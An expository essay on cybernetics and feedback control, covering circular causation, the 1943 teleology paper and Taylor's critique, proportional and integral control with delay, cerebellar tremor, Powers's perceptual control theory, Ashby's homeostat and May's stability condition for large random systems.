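# Feedback between systems and their environments: cybernetics, self-maintenance and the control of automated systems

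## Circular causation and the basic terms of cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of systems that act on their surroundings and are changed in turn by the results. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, from the Greek for "steersman", and its founders applied the same few ideas to machines, animals and societies. A heated room illustrates these ideas.

A thermostat senses the temperature of the air. It switches a heater on when the air falls below 20 °C and off once the air has warmed. The heater changes the temperature, which in turn determines whether the heater runs. Which one counts as the cause depends on where in the cycle one starts. Cyberneticians call this circular causation. A chain of effects returns to its start, so what a system does changes what later happens to it.

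The American Society for Cybernetics' *Pre-History of Cybernetics* makes drawing a boundary between a system and its environment the first step in analysing any circular process. The system is the set of variables that an observer chooses to treat as one unit, and the environment is the set of variables outside it that affect it or that it affects. The heated room allows more than one sensible choice. A heating engineer may count the thermostat and heater as the system and the air as its environment. Someone working out the fuel bill would include the air and the walls in the system too, and leave only the weather outside. Later cyberneticians also studied the observer who makes this choice.

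If somebody opens a window in January, the cold draught is a disturbance, a change from outside that would move the regulated variable if nothing opposed it. The thermostat and heater oppose it. Together they form the regulator (engineers also say "controller"), the part of the loop that acts to keep chosen variables within chosen limits. They do this by negative feedback, in which a deviation causes a change that reduces the deviation. "Negative" refers only to the direction of the correction. Whether the room temperature settles or oscillates depends on the correction's strength and delay.

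Suppose an electrician wires the switch backwards, so that the heater runs when the air is too warm and stays off when it is too cold. A room one degree above 20 °C now heats up until its walls lose heat as fast as the heater supplies it. A room one degree below gets no heat and cools to the outdoor temperature. This is positive feedback, in which a deviation causes a change that enlarges it. Cziko's chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, where each pass round the loop amplifies the sound until the system howls. Cziko also traces feedback that corrects deviations back to the third century BC, some two thousand years before any general theory of feedback, when Ktesibios of Alexandria kept the water in a clock at a constant level, much as a float and valve do in a toilet tank.

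### Purpose without a cause in the future

People naturally say that the heater runs in order to bring the room to 20 °C. Taken literally, this explains a present event by one that has not happened yet. Philosophers call explanation by purpose "teleology", and by the early twentieth century many scientists distrusted it because it seemed to put the cause after its effect.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to rescue the idea of purpose. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Wiener and Bigelow had spent part of the war working on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was unsuccessful, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between a present state and an intended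 one.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes an object only by its inputs (outside events that modify it) and its outputs (changes it produces outside), leaving aside its internal construction. It then classifies behaviour through a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock does not, because there is no final condition toward which its hands move, even though people design clocks for a purpose.

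The most important distinction within purposeful behaviour is whether signals from the goal continue to guide the action. A snake strikes too fast for signals from the frog to alter the strike once it has begun. A torpedo keeps receiving signals from the ship and steers by the error, the difference between its current state and the final state. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for this second type of behaviour, so teleology means purpose controlled by negative feedback. The paper also separates predictive from non-predictive pursuit (a cat runs toward where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to) and applies the same scheme to machines and animals.

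At each moment, the torpedo steers by a signal from the ship's present position. The signal turns the rudder, which changes the torpedo's bearing and therefore the next signal. The eventual hit causes none of this, and if the ship has already sunk, the torpedo still steers by whatever signals reach it. Cziko describes this as present causes having present effects, with the causation running in a circle. Heylighen (1993), in *Cybernetics*, likewise credits circular mechanisms with reconciling goals and causes.

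The 1943 paper is more evasive about causality than these summaries. It places causality outside its scope and calls purposefulness, as it defines the term, "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on the history of these arguments, considers three readings of that remark. Nahas finds it most likely that the remark is about perspective, with purpose belonging to the description of behaviour from outside and cause to the description of the internal mechanism. On that reading, the paper never quite offers the circular explanation for which it became famous, though that explanation is sound and follows easily from the paper's own examples.

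The comparison with machines was not entirely new either. According to Nahas, Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher whose courses Wiener had attended, wrote about thermostats in a 1917 article. Perry doubted that keeping an equilibrium amounted to purpose. He thought purpose required an animal that tries one act after another and keeps the one that works, because only then has it adopted something as a means.

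### Richard Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), which *Philosophy of Science* published alongside a reply in its October issue. Taylor went through the paper's definitions one at a time. His most damaging point, as Nahas reports it, concerns the paper's own examples of machines without purpose. A roulette wheel with a weight on it comes to rest in a definite position, and a clock that breaks down at midnight on the first of January reaches a definite correlation with an event. By the 1943 definition, the wheel acquires a purpose when it is weighted, and the clock acquires one when it breaks down.

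Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, observed with some irritation that there seemed to be little in their paper to which Taylor did not object. They conceded his point about the roulette wheel, widening their scheme to admit passive purposeful behaviour and placing the weighted wheel there, next to the compass needle. But they still insisted that purpose must be recognisable from the act, without speculation about the structure of the thing that acts. They asked the reader to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and to consider what difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a set of sensors and controls was steering.

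That reply is consistent, but it makes "purposeful" apply to so much that the word distinguishes little. Taylor's counterexamples count against the broad definition of a goal but largely leave the narrower notion of feedback unaffected. A thermostat draws on a separate supply of energy and releases it according to an error, whereas the weighted wheel has no such supply and the broken clock receives no signal from midnight.

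Taylor also makes the more serious point that some goals do not exist. King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, but no signals from it can have guided them. The heated room presents the same difficulty, since on a very cold night the air may never reach 20 °C, and in any case 20 °C is not an object that could send signals. The thermostat compares the sensed temperature with a setting that already exists in the device. Cziko's *The Things We Do* explains a car's cruise control in the same way, with a stored speed as the goal. This solves the problem of the missing goal and makes it plainer still that nothing acts from the future. However, finding the setting requires looking inside the device, which the method of 1943 had ruled out, and it is then fair to ask who put the setting there.

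### The Macy conferences, Wiener and Ashby

Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation in New York brought mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and social scientists to a series of meetings on "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". They shared an interest in how a system's outputs return as inputs and influence what it does next. Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact* recounts a later interview in which the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who took part in the meetings, called the 1943 essay "the first great paper on cybernetics". At the seventh meeting the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that the group had begun by treating organisms *as if* they were feedback mechanisms and had slid into saying that they *were*, with much the same evidence as before.

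Wiener's book *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, while the meetings were under way. Its subtitle, *Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, reflects what it added to the earlier paper, which Pickering lists as the flow and processing of information, digital computing, psychology and psychiatry. The emphasis on information changed how people thought about a loop. In the heated room, a small current through the thermostat governs a heater thousands of times more powerful, and the current matters for regulation because it carries information about the temperature. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who chaired the conferences, describes the whole problem as one of signals in closed paths, with considerations of energy "immaterial". That holds for the logic of control, but less well for an organism,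 which has to find the energy to keep its loops running.

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby examined how a nervous system built from ordinary physical parts could come to behave adaptively. He counted behaviour as adaptive if it kept a few "essential variables", such as body temperature, within the limits needed for survival. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) generalised the subject to every possible machine, focusing on what a machine does rather than what it is made of. The book also gave the field a way to count the states and actions available to a regulator and so work out how much it could control.

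### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it acts without step-by-step human instruction. A thermostat has a modest degree of this operational independence because it switches on the heater by itself, but it lacks the self-maintaining autonomy that theorists of living systems often mean by the word. A system has self-maintaining autonomy when it produces and preserves the conditions of its own existence.

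If the heater fails and the room falls to 5 °C, the thermostat still works and its switch stays closed, because its survival does not depend on the temperature it regulates. In a human body, the corresponding failure is fatal. When the core temperature drops far enough, the nerves and muscles that would have restored it stop working too.

A system whose survival depends on the variable it regulates may still not maintain itself as an organism does. At the Macy meeting of 1952, Ashby described the organism as a mechanism whose fundamental task is to keep itself alive, and compared its regulated quantities to readings on a ship's dials that must stay within a certain range. Nahas's objection that the dials have nothing to do with the ship's continued existence seems too strong, since excessive boiler pressure may sink the ship. But keeping the pressure steady does not produce the boiler, and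 a ship does not replace its own corroded plates. A body continually rebuilds the tissues that regulate it, using food that those tissues help it obtain. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later based their theory of autopoiesis on this kind of self-production.

A thermostat's goal also differs from an organism's in its source. Somebody set the thermostat to 20 °C for the comfort of the people in the room. Nahas calls such a purpose extrinsic because it comes from a maker or user, and contrasts it with the intrinsic purposes of an organism, a distinction that goes back to Aristotle and Kant. The philosopher Hans Jonas likewise complained that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with having one. Philosophers of biology still disagree about whether self-maintenance is what makes a purpose intrinsic.

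The two kinds of autonomy can vary separately. An ox at the plough has little operational independence, since it turns when the driver tells it to, yet its body maintains itself. A thermostat that learned the household's hours and adjusted its own dial would need much less instruction than an ordinary one, but people would still have to build and repair it.

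## How negative feedback holds a variable steady, and how it becomes unstable

The thermostat in the heated room can only switch its heater on or off. Suppose the householder replaces this system with a unit that can warm or cool the air, and that works harder the further the room is from 20 °C. Engineers call this proportional control, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out how close to 20 °C the room will stay.

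An open window would leave the room 10 degrees below its 20 °C setting if nothing opposed it. For each degree of error, the unit supplies enough heat to warm the room by 4 degrees. Once the room has settled, the sensor reads 18 °C, which is 2 degrees below the setting, so the unit supplies 8 degrees of warming and offsets all but 2 degrees of the window's cooling. At 19 °C the unit would supply only 4 degrees of warming and the room would cool, while at 17 °C it would supply 12 and the room would warm.

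Let d be the error that the disturbance would cause on its own, x the error that remains, and K the gain, which is how strongly the loop responds to a deviation of a given size. The regulator removes K times x, so

x = d − Kx, and therefore x = d/(1 + K).

With d = 10 and K = 4, x is 10/5, or 2. A gain of 9 would leave an error of 1 degree, and a gain of 99 would leave a tenth of a degree. No gain brings the error to zero, because at zero error the unit would supply nothing to counter the open window. A regulator that sensed the window could act before any error appeared, but this one senses only the room. The course notebook *First-order system with proportional control*, from Dynamics and Control, derives the same fraction, 1/(K + 1), for a change of setting. The fraction does not depend on how quickly the system responds, so waiting longer will not reduce it.

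### Accumulating the error

Integral control, in which the unit keeps a running total of its errors, does help. Suppose that each minute the unit adds half of the current error to its output, and that the room responds at once. The error starts at 10 degrees, so the output rises to 5 and the error falls to 5. A minute later the output is 7.5 and the error 2.5. The output keeps changing while any error remains, so it can settle only when the error is zero and the unit is supplying the full 10 degrees lost through the window. The accumulated output then equals the steady disturbance it has to cancel, which is the simplest case of what engineers call the internal model principle.

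But if somebody now shuts the window, the running total keeps the unit supplying 10 degrees of warming that the room no longer needs, and the room overheats until errors in the opposite direction have reduced the total. MIT's *Integral Feedback* (2025) states that an integral term usually makes a loop less stable, and that designers often readjust the other terms to compensate. Designers tend to combine a proportional term, which responds at once, with an integral term, which removes the remaining error. According to Stanford's lecture notes *Integral action*, industry uses this combination widely.

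### What delay does

Write k for the share of the error that the unit adds to its output at each step (a half, in the example above). The error then follows the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t).

Each error is 1 − k times the one before, so the loop settles for any k between 0 and 2. When k is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks steadily, and when k is exactly 1, it vanishes in one step. Between 1 and 2, the correction overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. At 2, the error alternates between +10 and −10 forever, and above 2, the swings grow.

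Now let the sensor's reading reach the unit one step late:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1).

This loop settles only for k between 0 and 1. The table shows both loops at k = 1.2, starting from a deviation of 10 in a room that had been exactly at its setting until then.

| Step | Reading on time | Reading one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −14.00 |
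| 4 | 0.02 | −11.60 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 5.20 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 19.12 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 12.88 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −10.06 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −25.52 |

The delayed loop goes wrong between steps 2 and 3. By step 2 the deviation has crossed zero to −2, but the unit is still acting on the reading of +10 from step 1, so it pushes the variable down by another 12. The correction now adds to the deviation instead of opposing it. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this in 1943 as feedback that becomes "positive instead of negative for certain frequencies of oscillation".

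We can find the limit of 1 by looking for solutions in which each error is a fixed multiple, λ, of the one before. Substituting this into the delayed rule gives λ² − λ + k = 0, whose two roots multiply to k. When k is above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair, so the error oscillates and the size of its swings changes by a factor of √k at each step. The swings stay the same size at k = 1 and grow by nearly 10 per cent a step at k = 1.2, where the factor is about 1.095. The delayed loop settles without overshooting only when k is 1/4 or less, whereas the prompt loop can do so with any k up to 1. The single step of delay also halves the range of gains at which the loop settles at all.

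Because of delay, engineers cannot simply raise K to remove the last of the error. The formula x = d/(1 + K) assumes that the loop settles, which it may not. If the proportional loop runs in whole steps with K = 4, an error of 10 degrees produces 40 degrees of warming, which leaves the room 30 degrees too hot, and the loop responds with 120 degrees of cooling. William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, showed that a loop calculated in this way settles only if its gain is smaller than 1. Real outputs take time to change, so Powers let the output move only a fraction of the way to its new value at each step. The best fraction is 1/(1 + K), here a fifth, which takes the room to its final error of 2 degrees in one step. Twice that fraction makes the temperature oscillate endlessly. A radiator that warms up gradually can therefore make a high gain usable, although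 a late temperature reading increases the risk that a high gain will make the loop unstable.

### Runaway growth

If a loop adds to the deviation instead of opposing it, the sign in the formula changes and x = d/(1 − G), where G is the gain of the positive feedback. When G is below 1, positive feedback amplifies a disturbance, but the deviation still settles. A disturbance of 10 ends as a deviation of 20 when G is 0.5, 100 when G is 0.9 and 1,000 when G is 0.99. At G = 2 the formula gives −10, which makes no sense because the deviation would be in the opposite direction to its cause. Powers warns that the algebra breaks down here. Each pass round the loop actually adds twice as much as the pass before, so the deviation grows from 10 to 30 to 70 to 150.

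Such growth continues until a limit outside the formula stops it. In the room with the backwards switch, that limit was heat loss through the walls. A howling loudspeaker gets no louder once its amplifier reaches full power. In both cases the gain falls as the variable grows, until another pass around the loop adds nothing. Software can also form such loops when its outputs change the data it later receives.

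Powers expected positive feedback to be rare in behaviour. Useful amplification needs a gain just below 1, and muscles tire and surroundings change, so an animal relying on it would always be close to instability. This is a good argument against steady amplification, but a weaker one against processes that depend on runaway growth, such as a nerve impulse, which builds by positive feedback and ends when the channels that carried it shut.

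### Wiener on tremor

During their wartime work, Wiener and Bigelow came to think that feedback guides a hand to a pencil much as it guides a ship's steering engine. Engineers knew that if a steering engine's feedback was too abrupt and there was some delay, the rudder overshot, the correction overshot further the other way, and the mechanism went into a wild oscillation, which they called hunting. Wiener recalls that he and Bigelow therefore asked the physiologist Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot in this way when they reach for something. Rosenblueth replied at once that some do, in a condition called purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

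The chapter on feedback in Wiener's *Cybernetics* opens with two patients. The first has tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that destroys the nerve pathways carrying information about the position of the legs, so his feedback loop has lost its sensor. He watches his feet as he walks and falls over if blindfolded. The second has a damaged cerebellum and seems well while he sits still. When offered a cigarette, he swings his hand past it, then past it again on the way back, and he spills a whole glass of water before it reaches his mouth. Wiener compared him to a badly designed thermostat that makes a house's temperature swing violently. The 1943 paper had already suggested that controlling such feedback might be the cerebellum's main function.

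Wiener regarded Rosenblueth's answer as "a most significant confirmation" of the idea. The prediction was successful, but a resemblance doesn't show which part of the loop is faulty. When a hand oscillates, its corrections might be too strong or too late.

Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, separated these possibilities. They strapped the arms of 11 patients and 11 healthy people of similar age into a robotic frame that left only the elbow free, and asked them to follow a dot whose path combined 15 sine waves, so that nobody could learn it. The patients' corrections were as strong as those of the healthy group but lagged well behind. A model reproduced this difference when only the healthy version included a Smith predictor, which uses the commands already sent to the arm to estimate where the arm is now, before sensory feedback arrives.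 That estimate matters because the delay between sensing and moving is roughly 50 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the sense and the task, according to *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*.

Five years later, Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, used a freer reaching task in virtual reality with 17 patients and 18 healthy people. They estimated the feedback delay at 144 milliseconds in the patients and 123 in the healthy people. The patients' gain was lower, at 1.0 against 1.3. When the researchers simulated patients with the gain of healthy people, tracking became slightly worse, which suggests that weaker corrections help keep a slower loop stable. The delayed loop in the table would also need a lower gain to be stable.

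Wiener was right to look for the fault in the feedback loop, but "excessive feedback" describes these patients poorly, because they did not correct more strongly than healthy people in either study. Delay explains the tremor better, though it may not explain all of it. Both studies fitted models to people following a moving target and did not trace the tremor itself to its source.

### Powers and the control of perception

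Powers thought that psychologists had misread Wiener's diagram of a feedback loop. The diagram shows an "input" arriving from outside, which they took for a stimulus to the senses. To an engineer, that input is the setting, like the 20 °C on a thermostat's dial. A person can turn the dial, but according to Powers nobody can directly change an organism's settings from outside, because they come from processes inside it. An experimenter can only ask the subject to adopt a setting.

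From this Powers developed perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms, like other control systems, "control input, not output", meaning that they control what they perceive and not what they do. A candle held under a thermostat's sensor keeps the heater off while the room goes cold, because the loop regulates the temperature at the sensor, and regulates the room's temperature only as long as the two match. Similarly, a driver in a gusty wind keeps moving the steering wheel to hold the view of the car in its lane nearly constant.

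Powers tested the idea with a handle and a cursor on a screen. The cursor's position was the sum of the handle's position and a slowly varying random disturbance, which subjects could not see or feel except through the cursor. They tried to hold the cursor level with a row of dots for a minute. Practised subjects kept it there with a typical variation of about 2 per cent of full scale, and the handle's movements mirrored the disturbance. Powers estimated the loop gain at 30 or more, which by the formula for proportional control leaves at most 1/31 of the disturbance, or about 3 per cent, uncorrected.

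In these experiments, the handle and the disturbance normally correlated above 0.99 in magnitude, while the controlled cursor normally correlated below 0.1 with either of them. An experimenter looking for the stimulus that moved the hand would have discarded the cursor as irrelevant, even though the subject could detect the disturbance only through the cursor.

Integral control mostly explains why the cursor's error and the handle's position were almost uncorrelated. Powers's data suggested that the handle's position followed the cursor's accumulated error. If so, the error at any moment corresponds to the handle's velocity, and over a long run a fluctuating position has almost no correlation with its own velocity. A near-zero correlation is therefore poor evidence that one variable in a loop does not affect another.

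In other runs, Powers reprogrammed the computer so that equal movements of the handle no longer moved the cursor by equal amounts. Most subjects noticed nothing and performed as well as before, but the curve relating the disturbance to the handle's position changed shape to match the new program. An observer could easily have mistaken that curve for a law of human behaviour, when its shape depended on the apparatus. In a more disruptive version, the effect of the handle reversed near the centre of the screen, which created a small region of positive feedback. Subjects jumped across it to the next stable position, and a few complained that the handle was broken.

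An experimenter can find out which variable a person is controlling by disturbing a variable, seeing whether the person's actions cancel the effect, and then checking that control fails when the person can no longer sense it. Powers showed subjects four cursors, each with its own disturbance and all moved by one handle, and asked them to choose one to hold still. The chosen cursor barely moved while the other three wandered. Subjects lost control of it when a strip of cardboard covered it, but not when the others were covered.

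These results show convincingly that people can do this task by controlling what they see. Powers wanted them to lead to a "scientific revolution in psychology and biology", but the main criticism of the theory is that its evidence comes from too narrow a range of tasks. *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory in tracking* (2020) found 13 studies that had simulated tracking with the theory's models, with 53 participants in total. The review concluded that people track toward their own settings and act against disturbances, and that stacked loops, in which the output of one becomes the setting of the next, can reproduce more complex tracking. It also listed findings from outside the theory that a simple loop handles badly. People often track in a series of short, separate movements. They also anticipate, and can briefly keep following a target after it disappears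 behind something.

Powers's disturbance avoided most of these difficulties because it contained little variation faster than one cycle in five seconds. At that pace, a delay of an eighth of a second hardly matters. It matters more in faster movement, where the work on cerebellar patients suggests that people rely on prediction. When Cao and colleagues showed patients and healthy people the next half-second of the target's path, both groups tracked it better, and the healthy group improved more. A defender of Powers could argue that people also perceive and control a predicted position. Even if they do, the theory would need to explain how the prediction forms, and the control of a cursor already in view does not explain this.

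Learning is the other large gap. None of the 13 studies modelled reorganisation, the process in the theory by which a persistent error triggers trial-and-error changes to the loops themselves until control returns.

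## Ashby's homeostat: a second loop that changes the first

The thermostat with the backwards switch would keep heating a warm room until somebody corrected the wiring. To recover without help, it would need a way to detect that its connections were failing, and other connections to replace them with. In the 1940s Ashby built a machine with both, which he called the homeostat. One of its loops opposes ordinary disturbances, as a thermostat does. A second loop changes the first loop's connections whenever the first loop fails.

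### The kitten and the fire

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used as his standard problem a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. The kitten may sniff at the flames, stalk them, or walk almost into them. A grown cat sits where it is moderately warm, moves closer when the fire burns low and jumps away from a falling coal. Ashby assumed that the cat is a determinate machine, meaning that the same state in the same surroundings always leads to the same behaviour. He also refused to explain any action by its later benefit. He wanted to know what changes inside such a machine when it learns, and why the change is usually for the better.

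By Ashby's figures, a person has about 50,000 genes and 10 billion nerve cells, so the genes are far too few to specify every connection. A designer could not get each part right separately either, because whether a signal to one part is correct depends on everything else in the arrangement. An engine driver may close the throttle by bending his elbow, for example, but if he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it.

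The grown cat's behaviour is adaptive by Ashby's definition because it keeps an essential variable, the temperature of the skin, within limits. Glucose in the blood is another such variable, with limits of about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. An observer can apply the definition without deciding what the animal ought to do. Ashby extended it as far as houses and car brakes, but he admitted that it left the awkward question of whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was the better adapted of the two.

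A determinate machine can change its way of behaving only if some of its variables are what Ashby called step-functions. A step-function holds one value for a time, then jumps to another and holds that, as the resistance of a fuse does when the fuse blows. The condition that triggers the jump is its critical state. To an observer who cannot see the step-functions, the machine's behaviour seems to change spontaneously, although the whole machine is still determinate.

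A system is ultrastable if it has many step-functions that set how its other variables affect one another, and if it keeps only those settings that do not lead to a critical state. For this to protect an animal, the critical states must lie inside the limits of survival. If the kitten's skin becomes painfully hot, a step-function jumps and the kitten responds to the fire differently. If the new response also leads to burning, another jump follows. The jumps stop when the kitten's behaviour keeps its skin at a tolerable temperature.

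### Four magnets and their switches

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit has to control how far its magnet deviates from the central position. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. A vacuum tube converts this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the deviation.

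Each unit sends its current to coils that turn the other three magnets, and can also send it to a coil of its own. Every magnet therefore turns according to a weighted sum of the deviations. On each connection, one control sets the direction of the effect and another sets its strength. Some settings bring all four magnets back to the centre after a push, while others make them swing away faster and faster.

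The operator can set these controls by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, and Ashby took their values from a published table of random numbers. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position, then moves again every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. The magnets' deviations serve as the essential variables, and the switches supply the step-functions.

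Ashby's simplest demonstration used a single unit with its output connected to its own input. He pushed the magnet aside and it returned. Then he reversed the connection, so the current now drove the magnet further away instead of restoring it. The magnet passed its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to restore stability. When Ashby reversed the connection again, the magnet ran away through three settings in succession before the fourth brought it back to the centre and the switch stopped. A final push showed that the unit now corrected itself. A single unit is stable under any setting that makes its feedback negative.

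Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons (the flaps that roll an aeroplane) are reversed. An ordinary automatic pilot wired this way would increase every roll until the aeroplane crashed. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but would start changing its connections once the roll passed a set limit.

### Reversals, a glass fibre and punishment

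With two units connected to each other, Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. Both magnets swung away from their central positions, and unit 1's switch reached a stable setting on its first move. Pushing unit 2 upwards now sent unit 1 down, where before the reversal it had sent it up. The switch had reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, so the two reversals cancelled and the feedback round the loop was negative again. A ring of three units compensated in the same way.

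Ashby also tried complications he thought of only after finishing the machine. In one, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so they could only move together. The system became unstable, switched, and settled. When he lifted the fibre off, it became unstable again, because the new setting worked only with the fibre in place. This test gives better evidence than the reversals did that a machine can adapt to something its designer did not foresee.

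In a "training" experiment, Ashby pushed unit 1 and watched unit 2. If unit 2 moved in the same direction, he punished the machine by forcing unit 3 past its limit, which set off the switches. After two punishments, unit 2 moved in the opposite direction, and it did so again in the next two tests. In another experiment, he repeatedly reversed one connection to imitate an animal that moves between two environments. The switch moved from a setting that suited only one environment to the next setting, which happened to suit both, and stopped there.

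Ashby got a less obviously desirable result when he repeatedly pushed unit 1 through the same angle. Unit 2's switch moved until it reached a setting that transmitted very little of the push, and stayed there. Ashby saw this as an explanation of habituation, in which animals respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. But unit 2 had only weakened its connection to the source of the disturbance. That counts as a success under Ashby's rule, though an animal that lost a useful response this way might be worse off.

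In 1952 Ashby presented the machine as an "objective and independent test" of his reasoning. In *The Homeostat*, a chapter of the 1960 edition, he said more modestly that he had built it to display the properties of ultrastable systems. The later description is fairer, because he built the machine to fit the definition of such systems. Its success shows that a determinate machine can work this way, but not whether brains do.

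For living things, Ashby relied on observations such as the zoologist Herbert Jennings's work on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When Jennings ran a stream of carmine particles over it, the animal bent aside, then reversed the beat of its cilia, shrank into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. This behavior only partly resembles the homeostat's. Ashby defined trial and error as a process in which each trial is no better than the last, "but only different". *Stentor* usually began with the mild responses and left the most drastic until last, which suggests that part of the search had already taken place through evolution.

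### Why a large homeostat would take for ever

Ashby devoted a chapter to his machine's failures. The homeostat is either adapted or not, with no gradual improvement. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, it usually loses the first adaptation, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. The most serious failure is that adaptation can take far too long. If each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine tests ten settings a second, it will find a setting for one environment in about a second. Finding a single setting that suits twenty environments would take about 3 billion centuries.

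Ashby calculated that 35 two-valued step-functions could supply a person with ten new settings a second for seventy years without a repeat, so settings are not in short supply. The difficulty is keeping a partial success. To show this, he imagined a system of N variables, each with a probability p of becoming stable in any second, and compared three arrangements. The table uses his example of a thousand variables and a probability of one half.

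| Arrangement | Average wait | With N = 1,000 and p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All variables must become stable in the same second | 1/pᴺ | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| They become stable one after another, and each stays stable | N/p | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| They search at the same time, and each stays stable | About 1/p for each variable | 2 seconds for a typical variable, about 11 for the slowest |

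*Design for a Brain* gives about 8 minutes and half a second for the last two cases. Those figures do not follow from its own formulas, but correcting them does not change the argument. In the first arrangement, the chance of success in any given second is one half to the power of 1,000, and if one variable fails, the other 999 successes are lost. The trials in the other arrangements are just as blind, and they take less time only because successes are kept. Ashby pointed out that crystals form in the same way, with molecules joining one at a time, because billions would never happen to fall into place at once.

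When parts are completely separate, what one learns does not carry over to the others. Ashby cited an experiment in which a sea anemone was given filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth and learned to reject it. The other side still accepted the paper and had to learn separately. Parts that never affect each other also cannot handle a task that needs coordination. A learner driver who changes gear may swerve towards the pavement, and has to learn to keep gear changing and steering from interfering with each other while still using both to drive the car.

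Ashby therefore concluded that an adaptive system needs partly independent parts, with connections that are active only at some times. He thought variables that stay constant for long periods could provide this independence, since a part that isn't changing passes no disturbance on. The argument is convincing for the two extremes, but the calculation is optimistic for cases between them. It assumes that each part can detect its own success and that later changes elsewhere will not undo it. When parts interact, stabilising one may unsettle another, and the search then takes longer than the lower rows of the table suggest.

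### Large random systems and May's condition

The calculation also takes the probability p as given. In an appendix, Ashby tried to find out how likely a randomly connected system is to be stable. He filled square tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9, each representing the effect of one variable on another, and tested whether the system would return to rest. He wrote that the results "prove little", but they suggested that large systems assembled at random are seldom stable.

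Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, describes what followed. In 1970 Gardner and Ashby used computer simulations to study how stability depends on connectance, the share of possible connections that actually exist. Their systems, of 4, 7 and 10 variables, suggested that stability gives way rather suddenly as connectance rises. Robert May then derived a general condition in 1972. A large random system is almost certainly stable if

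σ√(nC) < d

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is the larger. Here n is the number of variables, C the connectance and σ the typical strength of an effect. The remaining term, d, measures how strongly each variable returns to its resting value when left alone.

The condition comes from the system's eigenvalues, numbers that describe how particular combinations of deviations grow or die away. A combination dies away if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative. The random effects alone spread the eigenvalues over a disc centred on zero, with radius σ√(nC). Self-regulation shifts the disc to the left by d, and the system is stable only if the entire disc then lies to the left of zero. With σ = 0.5, C = 0.1 and d = 1, a system reaches the limit at 40 variables.

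Many ecologists had believed that a richer web of species would absorb disturbances better, so May's result surprised them. The result fits with Ashby's argument for partly independent parts. A hundred fully connected variables with σ = 0.2 and d = 1 give 0.2 × √100, or 2, which is twice the limit. If we divide the same variables into ten separate groups of ten, each group gives 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63, and will probably be stable.

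May assumed that the system has a resting point, that deviations from it are small, and that every variable would be stable on its own. He also drew each effect independently from a distribution with an average of zero, so knowing the effect of foxes on rabbits doesn't help predict the effect of rabbits on foxes. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls this a null model and says that May intended it as "something of a polemic". He used it to challenge ecologists to say which features of real ecosystems keep them stable.

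Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, answered by changing how the two species in each pair affect each other. If every interaction is between a predator and its prey, the limit in the example above rises from 40 species to 304. If each pair is randomly assigned either to compete or to help each other, it falls to 15. The average effect is zero in all three cases, and the limits differ because of the feedback within each pair. More rabbits mean more foxes, which mean fewer rabbits, so that loop is negative. Two species that help each other form a positive loop, and so do two competitors, since a gain for one weakens the rival that was holding it back.

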